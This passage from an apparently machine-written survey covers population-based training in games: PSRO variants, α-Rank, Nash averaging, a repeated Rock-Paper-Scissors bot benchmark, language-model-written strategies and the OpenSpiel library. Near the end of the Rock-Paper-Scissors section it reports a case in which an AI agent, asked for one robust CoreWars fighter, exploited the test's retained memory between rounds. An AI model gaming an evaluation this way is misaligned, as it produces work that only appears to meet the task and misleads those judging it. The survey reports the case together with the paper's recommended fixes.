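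Wang and colleagues recommend judging every population by its least exploitable mixture, which they call the minimum-regret constrained profile, a term from 2010. The mixture's NashConv is zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. In round 2, the mixture is about 41% strategy 1 and 59% strategy 3 for both methods, and its NashConv is 2.45.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because it has to check many mixtures and each check requires a best response from the full game. Where that is impractical, Wang and colleagues suggest judging all the populations with the same solver, choosing the one that finds the least exploitable mixtures across the runs.

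The choice of measure changed several comparisons. In an artificial game with 100 strategies per player, fictitious play seemed to lead double oracle for the first 30 rounds when each was evaluated with its own solver, but the lead disappeared when both were evaluated with the same solver. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed far better than double oracle, but the two were almost level when both were evaluated with the equilibrium. When both were evaluated with projected replicator dynamics, which found less exploitable mixtures, that method had a small lead late in the run.

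Wang and colleagues name the original PSRO paper and the α-Rank study by Muller and colleagues among those that used each solver to evaluate its own population. This affects the earlier section's finding that equal weights made slow progress in two-player Kuhn poker. When Wang and colleagues ran fictitious play on that game, its population looked much better after about 20 rounds when evaluated with equilibrium weights than with equal weights. Double oracle still did better, so the earlier ranking may be right but the gap may be overstated.

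They also noticed that an equal-weight mixture of double oracle's policies became more exploitable over much of the Leduc run. They conjecture that later policies are specialists, good at exploiting a flaw in the current equilibrium but poor at poker in general. Such a policy would rank low by average payoff and might get no weight in the final mixture. The population still needs it, because without it the solver could not detect the flaw in that equilibrium.

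In large games nobody can compute exact best responses, so researchers often pool the policies from all their runs and look for the best response in that pool. This can reverse the ranking of methods, because the pool may contain policies that exploit one method's weaknesses but none that exploit another's. In one poker comparison, fictitious play was more exploitable than the other method in the true game but less exploitable when measured against the pool.

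### Spinning tops and the AlphaStar league

The number of agents a population needs depends partly on how many styles of play beat one another in a cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and others, 2020), mentioned in the first section, represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at both ends because the weakest strategies lose to almost everything and near-perfect ones leave little to exploit. It is wider in the middle, where there are many flawed styles, each with its own counter.

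Suppose three mediocre styles form a cycle, and every better style beats all three. An agent that trains against only one of them may just learn the one that beats it, but an agent that beats all three must be better. So to guarantee progress, a population has to cover the whole cycle at its current level, which takes the most agents at middling skill and fewer near the top.

The evidence consists of payoff tables from nine real two-player games and proofs for an idealised class of games. The study measures the width by finding a table's equilibrium, grouping the agents that have weight in it, removing them and repeating this with the remaining agents. For the four invented agents of the first section, A, B and C form the first group and D forms the second.

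The sizes of these groups depend on which strategies the researchers happened to collect. An exact copy of A would enlarge the first group without adding a new style, if the solver spreads weight over both copies. Noisy results can also create cycles among agents of almost equal strength. The measurement needs a table of existing agents, so a laboratory can't use it to decide in advance how many to train for a new game.

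DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a league of agents that deliberately included specialists (Vinyals et al., 2019). The main agents played themselves and past members of the league, and they met an opponent more often the more they lost to it. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, because their job was to expose flaws for the main agents to fix. AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The league resembles PSRO in keeping old policies as opponents, but it chose them by win rate instead of solving for an equilibrium.

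### Rewarding agents for being different

Another way to get variety is to build it into the training rule. Bighashdel and colleagues trace several such rules back to rectified Nash, which Balduzzi and others proposed in 2019 for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. Each agent in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium opponents that the original agent beats or ties with. In the invented game, A's successor would train against A and B but not C. Building on each agent's strengths is meant to spread the population out and enlarge its "gamescape", the range of payoffs that mixtures of the population can produce.

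Muller and colleagues tried the rule on two-player Kuhn poker, where NashConv stayed roughly constant as the population grew. They traced what happened:

1. Both players start at random, and each trains a best response to the other's random policy. Player 2's new policy beats both of player 1's.
2. Player 1 may train only against policies that it beats, so it trains against the random policy again and gets the same result. Player 2 trains against player 1's equilibrium mixture and gets another policy that beats everything player 1 has.
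3. Player 1 has the same single opponent as before and learns nothing new. Player 2 therefore faces the same policies as before and repeats its earlier answers.

The populations kept growing but never contained more than five distinct policies between them. Muller and colleagues explain that the rule was meant for symmetric games, and Kuhn poker is not symmetric. In a symmetric game, an agent in the equilibrium always ties with itself, so it has at least one serious opponent. In Kuhn poker the second player has an advantage, and player 1 soon had only a random player to train against.

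The main experiment estimated each payoff from 100 simulated games. With noisier estimates, from only about 10 games each, rectified Nash reached low exploitability in rare runs. Random errors in the payoff table can change the mixture that a policy trains against, and so lead to a policy that exact payoffs would not have produced.

Later methods add a bonus for novelty to the new agent's ordinary payoff. Some measure how differently the agent behaves, for example by comparing the situations it reaches in play. Others compare its results with those of existing agents. Some measures aim to enlarge the gamescape, but Bighashdel and colleagues report that a larger gamescape needn't bring the population closer to equilibrium. As an extreme example, an agent that deliberately loses every game enlarges the gamescape because its results are unlike any other agent's, but it doesn't make the population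 harder to exploit.

Policy-space diversity, from 2023, tries to fix this by rewarding distance from every mixture of the existing policies. Expanding the set of mixtures can't raise population exploitability, but it may not lower it either, and a policy that deliberately loses would still count as new.

### Anytime and Efficient PSRO

McAleer and colleagues change the mixture instead. Their exact method, anytime double oracle, solves a separate game for each player, in which that player must choose from its population while the opponent can use any strategy in the full game. The player's solution is its population's least exploitable mixture. The opponent then adds to its own population a best response to this mixture, choosing a new one if several are equally good.

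When the population in the first example contains P and Q, the method finds the mixture of two thirds P and one third Q. Q and R both earn 2/3 against this mixture, and the method adds R because Q is already in the population. NashConv goes from 2 to 4/3 to 0, rather than 2 to 4 to 0. In general, NashConv never rises under this method, which reaches an exact equilibrium in at most as many rounds as the game has pure strategies.

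Large games have too many opposing strategies to solve this way. Anytime PSRO therefore trains one opponent by reinforcement learning while the mixture keeps adjusting to it. When the opponent finds a weakness, the mixture shifts weight towards policies that do better against that opponent. At the end of the round, the opponent joins its own side's population. Exploitability can rise in this version because a half-trained opponent may miss a weakness, but McAleer and colleagues found that it tended not to. Anytime PSRO did better than PSRO in all their experiments, which included Leduc poker. Its successor, Self-Play PSRO, adds two strategies per round, one of which averages the successive versions of a strategy during training.

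Bighashdel and colleagues repeat an objection to the reasoning behind the anytime method. Population exploitability never rises as agents are added, whichever solver is used, so wanting a steady decline is not a reason to train against the least exploitable mixture. A researcher could train with any solver and compute that mixture only once, at the end. It takes experiments to tell whether training against the mixture also produces more useful new agents.

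*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same one-sided game to avoid filling in the payoff table. Ordinary PSRO must simulate every new pairing before it can choose the next mixture. Going from 99 to 100 policies per player adds 199 cells, or 199,000 matches at 1,000 per cell. Efficient PSRO learns the mixture from the same games that train the new policy, so it needs no separate matches. It also carries over the weights from the previous round and trains several policies in parallel.

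Zhou and colleagues report that training ran 50 times faster and needed a tenth of the data, with exploitability similar to that of existing methods in Kuhn and Leduc poker. But Nash averaging and α-Rank need the payoff table that the method leaves out, so anyone who also wants to rank the agents would still have to run the matches after training.

### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

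All the methods so far pick a mixture, train a response to it and add the response without checking whether it helped. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that for any solver that uses only the payoff table, and any starting strategy, there is a game of any chosen size in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or adds every strategy first. The table contains no information about strategies outside it, so an adversary can design the game to make each best response nearly useless. In some of these games the equilibrium is a single strategy, and a solver with access to the full game would reach it within three rounds.

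Global PSRO tries out several additions before choosing one:

1. It assembles a pool of mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random.
2. It trains a response to each mixture, using one neural network that takes the mixture as an input.
3. For each response, it estimates what the population's exploitability would be with that response added. To do this, it uses the adjusting mixture and opponent from Anytime PSRO.
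4. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that was trained to test it.

The estimates can make a useless candidate policy look good. If the test opponent is poorly trained, the population may seem hard to exploit even though its mixture hardly uses the candidate. Global PSRO therefore adds a penalty that grows as the candidate's share of the mixture shrinks.

The experiments covered Kuhn and Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Every method had the same total number of training steps, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it used to test candidates. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, the largest game, averaged over the two players and four runs. NeuPL keeps all its policies in one network, and PSD-PSRO rewards policy-space diversity.

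| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO with equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with a Nash solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
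| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

Global PSRO finished with about a third of the exploitability of the best alternative, though NeuPL with α-Rank was ahead at the smallest budget. Anytime PSRO clearly led the Nash solver early in training but had no lead at the end, so its mixture seems to help most when training has to stop early. The diversity bonus reduced final exploitability from 0.230 to 0.149 with equal weights but raised it from 0.193 to 0.211 with the Nash solver.

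These figures are noisy because they are estimated with trained opponents, as exact best responses would take too much computation in this game. Global PSRO's estimated exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps. A growing population can't become more exploitable, so the rise must be estimation error. An error of that size is too small to explain the 0.086 gap between Global PSRO and the runner-up.

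Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Liar's Dice, Leduc and 5-card Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker an ordinary Nash solver could do slightly better, since a few policies soon cover most of such a small game. Removing the random mixtures from the pool or choosing among the candidates at random reduced performance most. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only modestly. The method works for two-player zero-sum games, and its developers expect population exploitability to be harder to compute with more players.

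### What a language model found

Li and colleagues, whose machine-written solvers appeared in an earlier section, asked whether training and evaluation should use different rules. Their system, AlphaEvolve, had a language model separately rewrite two pieces of code. One set the mixture to train against, and the other set the mixture used to judge the population. The code that did best on four training games used different rules for training and evaluation.

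Both rules use a form of regret matching, blended with a small preference for the best single policy. The training rule averages its weights over many steps and gives a bonus to rarely used policies, and both the preference and the bonus shrink as the population grows. The evaluation rule runs for longer, has no bonus and returns only its final weights.

Li and colleagues then removed or swapped parts to see which mattered. The table gives their scores as changes in exploitability, averaged over the middle half of the games in each set.

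| Change to the evolved solver | Four training games | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule for both jobs | 40% lower | 5% lower |
| Evaluation rule for both jobs | 3.8 times as high | 3.5 times as high |
| No bonus for rarely used policies | 4% higher | 3% lower |
| No regret matching | 196 times as high | 19 times as high |
| Simplified solver, one rule for both | 9% higher | 13% lower |

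The separate evaluation rule was unnecessary, since using the training rule for evaluation as well gave slightly better results. The diversity bonus made almost no difference. The simplified solver drops both and does better on games that were not used in AlphaEvolve's search. Li and colleagues conclude that the language model had fitted much of its code to the four training games. They ran the evolutionary search only once, so another run might have found a different solver.

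The evolved and simplified solvers each had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games after 100 rounds. The baselines were equal weights, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics, ordinary regret matching and, in two-player games, an exact Nash solver. Both new solvers also beat the baselines on thousands of random games with three to five players, where the baselines stopped improving before the halfway point.

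These comparisons have the flaw that Wang and colleagues identified in 2022. The researchers apparently judged each baseline's population by the mixture that baseline produced. The older solvers may have built worse populations, or built good ones and picked poor mixtures from them. Judging every final population by its least exploitable mixture would distinguish between these explanations, at least in the two-player games, where that mixture is practical to compute.

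## Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors against a fixed set of programs

The studies so far tested agents against one another or against opponents trained to exploit them, so the opponents differ from study to study. A simpler method is to test every new agent against the same outside programs. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) does this with 43 handwritten programs, or bots, from two contests that the computer scientist Darse Billings ran in 1999 and 2000. Contestants wrote 25 of the bots, and the other 18 are mostly simple targets, such as Rockbot, which always plays Rock. The game and the bots are part of OpenSpiel, the software library that the next section covers.

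### Why random play isn't enough

A match lasts 1,000 throws, each worth 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Bots know the moves played so far in the match but not who the opponent is. The equilibrium strategy plays each move with probability 1/3 and breaks even on average against any opponent. In the online discussion *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) barred random entries and told contestants they shouldn't want to enter one. A random program would finish in the middle of the rankings because it could not exploit the weaker programs he had promised to include.

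To win, a program has to predict its opponent, but a program that acts on predictions may become predictable itself. Iocaine Powder, the 1999 winner, deals with this by second-guessing its opponent. If it predicts Rock, the obvious reply is Paper. An opponent that predicts Paper will play Scissors, so the better reply is Rock. An opponent that predicts Rock will play Paper, so the better reply is Scissors. The program builds six such strategies from each of its predictors and plays the strategy with the best record in the match so far.

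### Three scores

Let u(π, b) be agent π's average wins minus losses in a match against bot b. The benchmark has three measures:

- Population return is the average of u(π, b) over all the bots.
- Within-population exploitability is the average margin by which the agent loses to its worst opponent among the bots, −min u(π, b).
- The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

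Suppose the population has only three bots: Rockbot; R226bot, which plays 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors; and Spoiler, a bot invented for this example. Three agents play against them. The first plays at random. The second counts the opponent's moves and plays whatever beats the most common one. The third does the same, but switches permanently to random play once it is 10 points behind. Spoiler keeps the same count of its own moves, so it can predict and beat any move based on that count. Ignoring the first few throws, the scores are as follows.

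| | Rockbot | R226bot | Spoiler | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move counter | 1,000 | 400 | −1,000 | 133 | 1,000 | −867 |
| Move counter with a fallback | 1,000 | 400 | −10 | 463 | 10 | 453 |

The random player is safe but only breaks even on average. The move counter earns more on average but loses every throw to Spoiler. With the fallback, no opponent can beat the move counter by more than 10 points on average, because it breaks even after switching to random play. A contributor to the 1999 discussion proposed this kind of fallback.

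Within-population exploitability is only a lower bound on exploitability in the full game. To estimate the difference, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learning agents against each bot. The best of the eight won by 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the best exploiter among the bots.

Noise instead raises measured exploitability, because the measure takes the worst of 43 results. A random player's score in a single match has a standard deviation of about 26 points. With 50 matches per bot, the worst of its 43 averages would be about 8 points below zero by chance alone. The study's random agent has an exploitability of 9.3 when averaged over 50 evaluations, while Randbot, which plays the same way, has an exploitability of 1.2 over 1,000 matches per opponent.

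### The agents of 2023

The table shows some of the original scores, with the bots for comparison.

| | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot, winner in 2000) | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder (bot) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
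| Randbot (bot) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Q-learning, ten-throw memory | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| DQN | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |

Q-learning and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and each trained against another learner of the same type. The best aggregate from any such pair was 7.6, barely above random play. (The paper prints 8.1 for Q-learning, but its other two figures give −9.1.) This is largely expected, because learning only from each other gives agents no incentive to practise against a bot that always plays Rock.

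The regret minimiser adapts during the match instead. It chooses among six simple rules, such as playing the opponent's last move or the move that beats it, and shifts towards those that have been working.

Chinchilla was not trained for the game. Before each throw, the researchers gave it the match history and asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and the agent played the move that would beat that prediction. Increasing the model's size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters hardly changed population return, which went from 198.6 to 201.0, but exploitability fell from 165.4 to 45.8, mainly because the larger model lost less to the strong bots.

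PopRL trained against the 43 bots and a second copy of itself, and also learned to identify which bot it was facing. It scored higher than any other learning agent, but it was tested on the same bots it had trained against. To measure how much this overlap can matter, Lanctot and colleagues tested a simpler agent, which earned about 220 per match when it trained on all the bots but only 120 to 130 against ten bots held out from training.

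### Programs written by a language model

Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), which Hennes and colleagues published in March 2026, is a version of PSRO that never trains on the 43 bots. Its oracle is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes a program to beat the equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. The prompt contains either the opponents' source code or summaries of what they do. The study compares three ways of producing the program:

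- Zero-shot: the model writes one program, and the loop accepts it as it is.
- Linear refinement: if the program loses to the mixture, the model rewrites it, up to ten times.
- AlphaEvolve: the evolutionary search from the previous section modifies many programs in parallel, favouring those that score best against the mixture.

After 20 rounds, the researchers played the final equilibrium mixture against the bots.

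| Method | Information about opponents | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Summaries | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 25.2 ± 20.3 | 25.4 ± 21.6 |
| Linear refinement | Code of top five | 159.8 ± 7.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
| Linear refinement | Summaries | 99.3 ± 29.9 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Zero-shot | Summaries | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
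| Zero-shot | None | 135.3 ± 10.2 | 614.2 ± 60.8 | −478.9 ± 70.2 |
| PSRO with a neural-network oracle | – | −108.9 ± 17.6 | 423.2 ± 28.0 | −532.1 ± 41.5 |

The ± figures look like standard errors over three to five runs, because the best runs are too far from the averages for the figures to be standard deviations. The standard deviation between single runs is therefore about twice the ± figure.

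AlphaEvolve has the lowest average exploitability, but its lead over linear refinement is well within the error. The evidence for its low return is clearer. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium gives weak programs little weight, so a powerful search favors resistance to strong programs and gains nothing from learning to exploit weak ones. Lanctot and colleagues expected this problem in 2017 from training against equilibria alone.

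The equilibrium can also leave too few opponents in the language model's prompt. It often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, as it did on Paper in the second round of the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors example, so a prompt that includes only opponents above a minimum weight may describe a single program. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to that program, writing a reply that beats it but is brittle against others. Always including the five highest-ranked opponents should prevent this. The aggregate scores only partly support the overfitting explanation.

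| | No filter | Top five | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement, code | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −125.8 ± 101.6 |
| Linear refinement, summaries | 67.7 ± 21.4 | −44.3 ± 105.7 | −26.4 ± 54.2 |
| Zero-shot, code | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 7.4 ± 45.0 |
| Zero-shot, summaries | 63.5 ± 11.4 | 55.8 ± 40.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |

Only the first row shows a clear advantage for the top five. The filter is also a weaker remedy than the minimum probabilities in projected replicator dynamics, because it changes the model's input but not the mixture the new program has to beat.

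Hennes and colleagues also had the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 predict each throw, as Chinchilla had done. It scored 126.0, about level with the best CSRO variant, but needed 1,000 model calls per match. A CSRO program needs none once it is written, and people can read it. The program with the highest return, 238.3, runs 32 predictors at once. After each throw, it multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the prediction was right. Each predictor's vote is the fifth power of its score. In the long run, a predictor that is always right has three times the score of one that is right a third of the time, and so 3⁵ = 243 times the vote. The design has much in common with Iocaine Powder, whose source code has been public for decades. Hennes and colleagues accept that the model's training data probably included strategies for the game, but argue that the model still had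 to work out replies to new opponents.

### What depends on the choice of bots

With a fixed population, scores from different years are on the same scale, so Hennes and colleagues could compare their 2026 results with Chinchilla's without running Chinchilla again. Adding an agent also leaves every existing score unchanged, whereas adding human players to the Atari table changed which programs tied for first under Nash averaging.

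The scores still depend on which bots are in the population. The move counter from the example is a real bot, Freqbot2. It averaged 133 against the three invented opponents, but it averages −342 against the real population and ranks 39th of 43. The easiest targets also dominate the average. Six bots, including Rockbot, account for two thirds of Chinchilla's population return, and without them that return would fall from 201 to 79.

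Exploitability can depend on a single opponent. The bot Russrocker4 has the eighth-highest population return, but one bot beats it by 530 points, so it drops to 29th on the aggregate score.

CSRO's poker test shows how a small population of opponents can determine the result of a comparison between agents. Agents play 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents: a near-equilibrium player computed with CFR+, a player that always calls, and a player that folds whenever it can.

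| | vs CFR+ | vs always call | vs always fold | Aggregate | Aggregate without always call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 14.4 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 | 28.7 |

CSRO leads because it is so good at exploiting the player that always calls. Without that opponent, the near-equilibrium strategy would score twice as much as CSRO.

Before the first contest, one contributor to the discussion predicted that the winner would be whichever program happened to suit the other entries. Billings replied that the exact field would have little effect on the outcome. Later results for the top programs mostly support Billings. Iocaine Powder came third in 2000 against a new field, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*. Bédard-Couture and Kharma, in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*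 (2019), found a program closely related to Iocaine Powder in second place on RPS Contest, an open website with thousands of entries.

Open contests are vulnerable to clones, however. Bédard-Couture and Kharma point out that submitting a hundred copies of a good bot would lower everyone else's ranking, and RPS Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that duplicates may be disqualified. No one can add copies to a closed population, but near-copies already in it still count more than once in the average. Apart from noise, exact copies don't affect within-population exploitability, because the worst result stays the same.

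A different set of bots can also expose different weaknesses. Chinchilla and Gemma both win almost every throw against a bot that plays whatever beats the opponent's last move. Yet *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) found that an agent based on GPT-4o did worse than chance against a bot that repeats the opponent's last move, a pattern people spot easily.

Researchers can also tune an agent to a fixed population without training on its bots, by testing many variants against them and choosing the one that scores best. The CSRO comparison does this with 14 variants. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case from CoreWars, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. An AI agent had to write one robust fighter, but it noticed that the test played 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and kept the fighter's memory between rounds.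 It wrote a fighter that tried two stock strategies and then stuck with the better one, which would not work if the memory were reset. The paper recommends randomising opponents and clearing the memory.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest a population that bots can join or leave over time, which would test whether an agent can cope with new strategies. Scores from different years would then not be directly comparable unless researchers also kept the original 43 bots as a separate test.

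## The OpenSpiel software library

Most of the methods described so far are available in OpenSpiel, a free software library for research on learning and search in games. Researchers at DeepMind, Google and the University of Alberta released it in 2019. In *OpenSpiel*, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) hoped the library would do for learning in many kinds of games what the Atari benchmark had done for single-agent learning.

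The library began with about 30 games. A tutorial by Gambit, a separate game-theory project, now lists 122 game names from the library, though some are variants of one game or wrappers that change another game's rules. The list includes Kuhn and Leduc poker, laser tag, Trade Comm, Sheriff and Colored Trails.

Version 1.6.11 of OpenSpiel came out in January 2026, according to OpenSpiel's *open_spiel* (2026), and depscope's *open-spiel*, a page in a software index, lists 1.6.13. Google DeepMind's *Releases* describes the recent versions as staging releases for OpenSpiel 2.0, prepared together with the Game Arena platform. The design of the core code is still changing, so researchers who use the library should record which version they used.

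OpenSpiel's developers aim for code that is easy to read and adapt rather than fast. For example, the *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) states that the library's old version of AlphaZero can handle games like Connect Four but is not designed to reach superhuman strength at chess or Go. The developers say they merge outside contributions at least every two weeks and list maintenance as the most important way to help.

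### What the status marks mean

OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* gives each algorithm one of three marks.

| Tool | What it does | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | Trains a population, with a choice of solver and oracle | Thoroughly tested |
| Rectified PSRO | Trains each agent against opponents it beats or ties with | Lightly tested |
| α-Rank | Ranks agents or strategy profiles | Thoroughly tested |
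| Nash averaging | Rates agents against an equilibrium mixture | Lightly tested |
| Voting methods | Rank agents by treating tasks as voters | Thoroughly tested |
| Replicator dynamics | Simulates and plots changing populations | Thoroughly tested |
| Exploitability | Computes exact best responses in small games | Thoroughly tested |
| Neural replicator dynamics | Applies the replicator idea to neural networks | Known problems |

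For many of the thoroughly tested algorithms, the developers checked the output against known values or reproduced published results. The marks describe the code rather than the method, so α-Rank has the top mark even though adding a copy of an agent can reorder its ranking. Nash averaging handles copies better but has a lower mark.

An algorithm with the top mark can still have faults. Neural fictitious self-play, which was compared with PSRO in the 2017 poker experiments, also has the top mark, but older release notes copied by the security company Safety list a convergence problem in one of the algorithm's two versions. The same notes also list fixes to Nash averaging.

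Users of Nash averaging can partly check the result by multiplying the table of log-odds by the computed equilibrium weights. If any agent's rating is positive beyond rounding error, the weights are not an equilibrium. This check doesn't show whether the code chose the most evenly spread equilibrium.

### Ranking four agents

The code below applies α-Rank to the four invented agents from the first section. The numbers are each agent's win rate minus its loss rate.

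```python
import numpy as np
from open_spiel.python.egt import alpharank, heuristic_payoff_table, utils

P = np.array([[ 0.0,  0.4, -0.4,  0.8],   # A
              [-0.4,  0.0,  0.2,  0.2],   # B
              [ 0.4, -0.2,  0.0,  0.4],   # C
              [-0.8, -0.2, -0.4,  0.0]])  # D

to_hpt = heuristic_payoff_table.from_matrix_game
tables = [to_hpt(P), to_hpt((-P).T)]
_, tables = utils.is_symmetric_matrix_game(tables)

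rhos, rho_m, pi, _, _ = alpharank.compute(tables, alpha=100)
alpharank.print_results(tables, True, pi=pi)
alpharank.sweep_pi_vs_alpha(tables, visualize=True)
```

It works as follows:

1. `P` holds the row player's payoffs. The game is zero-sum, so the column player's payoffs are `-P`, and `.T` swaps rows and columns so that each player's own choices label the rows.
2. `to_hpt` converts both tables to a more compact format, which the next subsection explains.
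3. The symmetry check finds that the two tables are identical and keeps only one.
4. `compute` works out the chance that each mutant takes over, builds the transition matrix and solves for its stationary distribution. It returns the takeover chances as `rhos` and the long-run shares as `pi`.
5. `print_results` prints the agents in order of their shares. Agents 0, 1 and 2, which are A, B and C, tie at 0.33, and agent 3, which is D, gets zero.
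6. The last line repeats the calculation for a range of α values and plots the scores.

Another plotting tool draws the transition matrix as a network of agents and arrows. The example code in the library's guide to the method of Omidshafiei and colleagues passes an undefined variable to `print_results`, so it stops with an error if copied unchanged. The code here uses `True` instead, which marks the tables as being in the compact format.

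The guide also ranks the 2019 study's policies for three-player Kuhn poker, and the five highest scores match the published ones. The payoff data comes with the library, so anyone can rerun the ranking and test how it changes with other settings.

The calculation takes only average payoffs as input, so the scores come without error bars. An analyst with the individual match results can add error bars by calling `compute` on each payoff table from the bootstrap described earlier.

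### Heuristic payoff tables

An ordinary payoff table has a cell for every assignment of strategies to players. If the players are interchangeable, the payoff to a strategy depends only on how many players use each one. A heuristic payoff table therefore has one row for each set of counts and gives the payoff to each strategy in use. For two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors, it has six rows, compared with nine cells in the ordinary table.

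| Players using Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff to Rock | to Paper | to Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – | 0 |

The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of players. The format cannot record which seat a player occupied, so it suits only games where the seat makes no difference.

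### One population or several

If the symmetry check reduces a two-player game to one payoff table, α-Rank uses a single population and scores agents. Otherwise, it uses one population per player and scores profiles. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors at large α, each of the three moves scores 0.33 with a single population, and each of the nine pairs of moves scores 0.11 with two.

The check requires identical tables, which measured results rarely produce. If a laboratory averages the results of A against B separately for each seating order, chance alone will make the averages differ, and the software will rank profiles. If the seats are equivalent, the analyst should pool the results from both orders before ranking.

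Pooling can mislead when the seats matter. Suppose agents A and B play a game in which one player moves first, and the first player receives these payoffs.

| First player | Second player is A | Second player is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Regardless of the opponent, A does better than B in the first seat and worse in the second. With two populations, α-Rank gives the whole score to the profile with A first and B second. With one population, it compares A's −0.1 against B with B's 0.1 against A and gives the whole score to B, so A scores zero despite being the better choice for the first seat.

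### Settings that change the scores

The guide's examples set α to 100, but whether that is large depends on the payoff units. In the biased Rock-Paper-Scissors game from the section on α-Rank, α = 100 produces a three-way tie. If the analyst divides every payoff by 100, for instance by recording dollars instead of cents, the same setting has the effect of α = 1, and Paper's score doubles to 67%.

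The guide recommends the sweep over α when the range of payoffs is unknown. Lanctot and colleagues explain that α must be high enough for the scores to match the theory of sink components. In games with several sinks, however, a high α makes the probability of leaving a sink too small for a computer to represent. In the concert game with populations of 50 and α = 100, the most likely escape from the Bach outcome has a probability of about e^(−9,800), which a computer rounds to zero. The same happens with the Stravinsky outcome. Any split of the time between the two concerts then solves the equations, although the true answer is half each, so a program has to report an error or return an arbitrary split.

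Rounding causes problems well before that. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so with populations of 50, the chance of staying at Bach rounds to exactly 1 once α passes about 0.4. If scores suddenly change or a sweep fails at high α, the analyst should check whether the game has more than one sink.

Population size matters most when agents tie. Suppose Y beats Z, Z beats X, and X and Y always draw. At large α, the scores are as follows.

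| Result between X and Y | Population size | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 50 | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Exact tie | 10 | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| X narrowly ahead | Any | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Y narrowly ahead | Any | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An X mutant has only a 1-in-50 chance of replacing a population of 50 Ys, so Y lasts a long time. In a smaller population, X replaces Y more often. One extra win for X in the data would remove Y's lead. The guide's examples don't set a population size, so the code uses its default. Users can work out the size from `rho_m`, the chance that a mutant with no advantage takes over, which equals 1 divided by the population size.

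Ties also need special handling because the formula for the takeover chance becomes zero divided by zero when two payoffs are equal. The code has to substitute 1/m and decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

Simulations of the replicator dynamics have a similar weakness. The Gambit tutorial uses OpenSpiel to simulate a population that starts at 30% Rock, 30% Paper and 40% Scissors, taking 100 steps of size 0.1. (The tutorial's code calls the step size `alpha`, which is unrelated to α-Rank's α.) An exact solution would repeat the same loop forever, but the simulated loop widens by about 18% over the run because each step follows a straight line where the true path curves. Smaller steps reduce the error.

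### Checking results with Gambit

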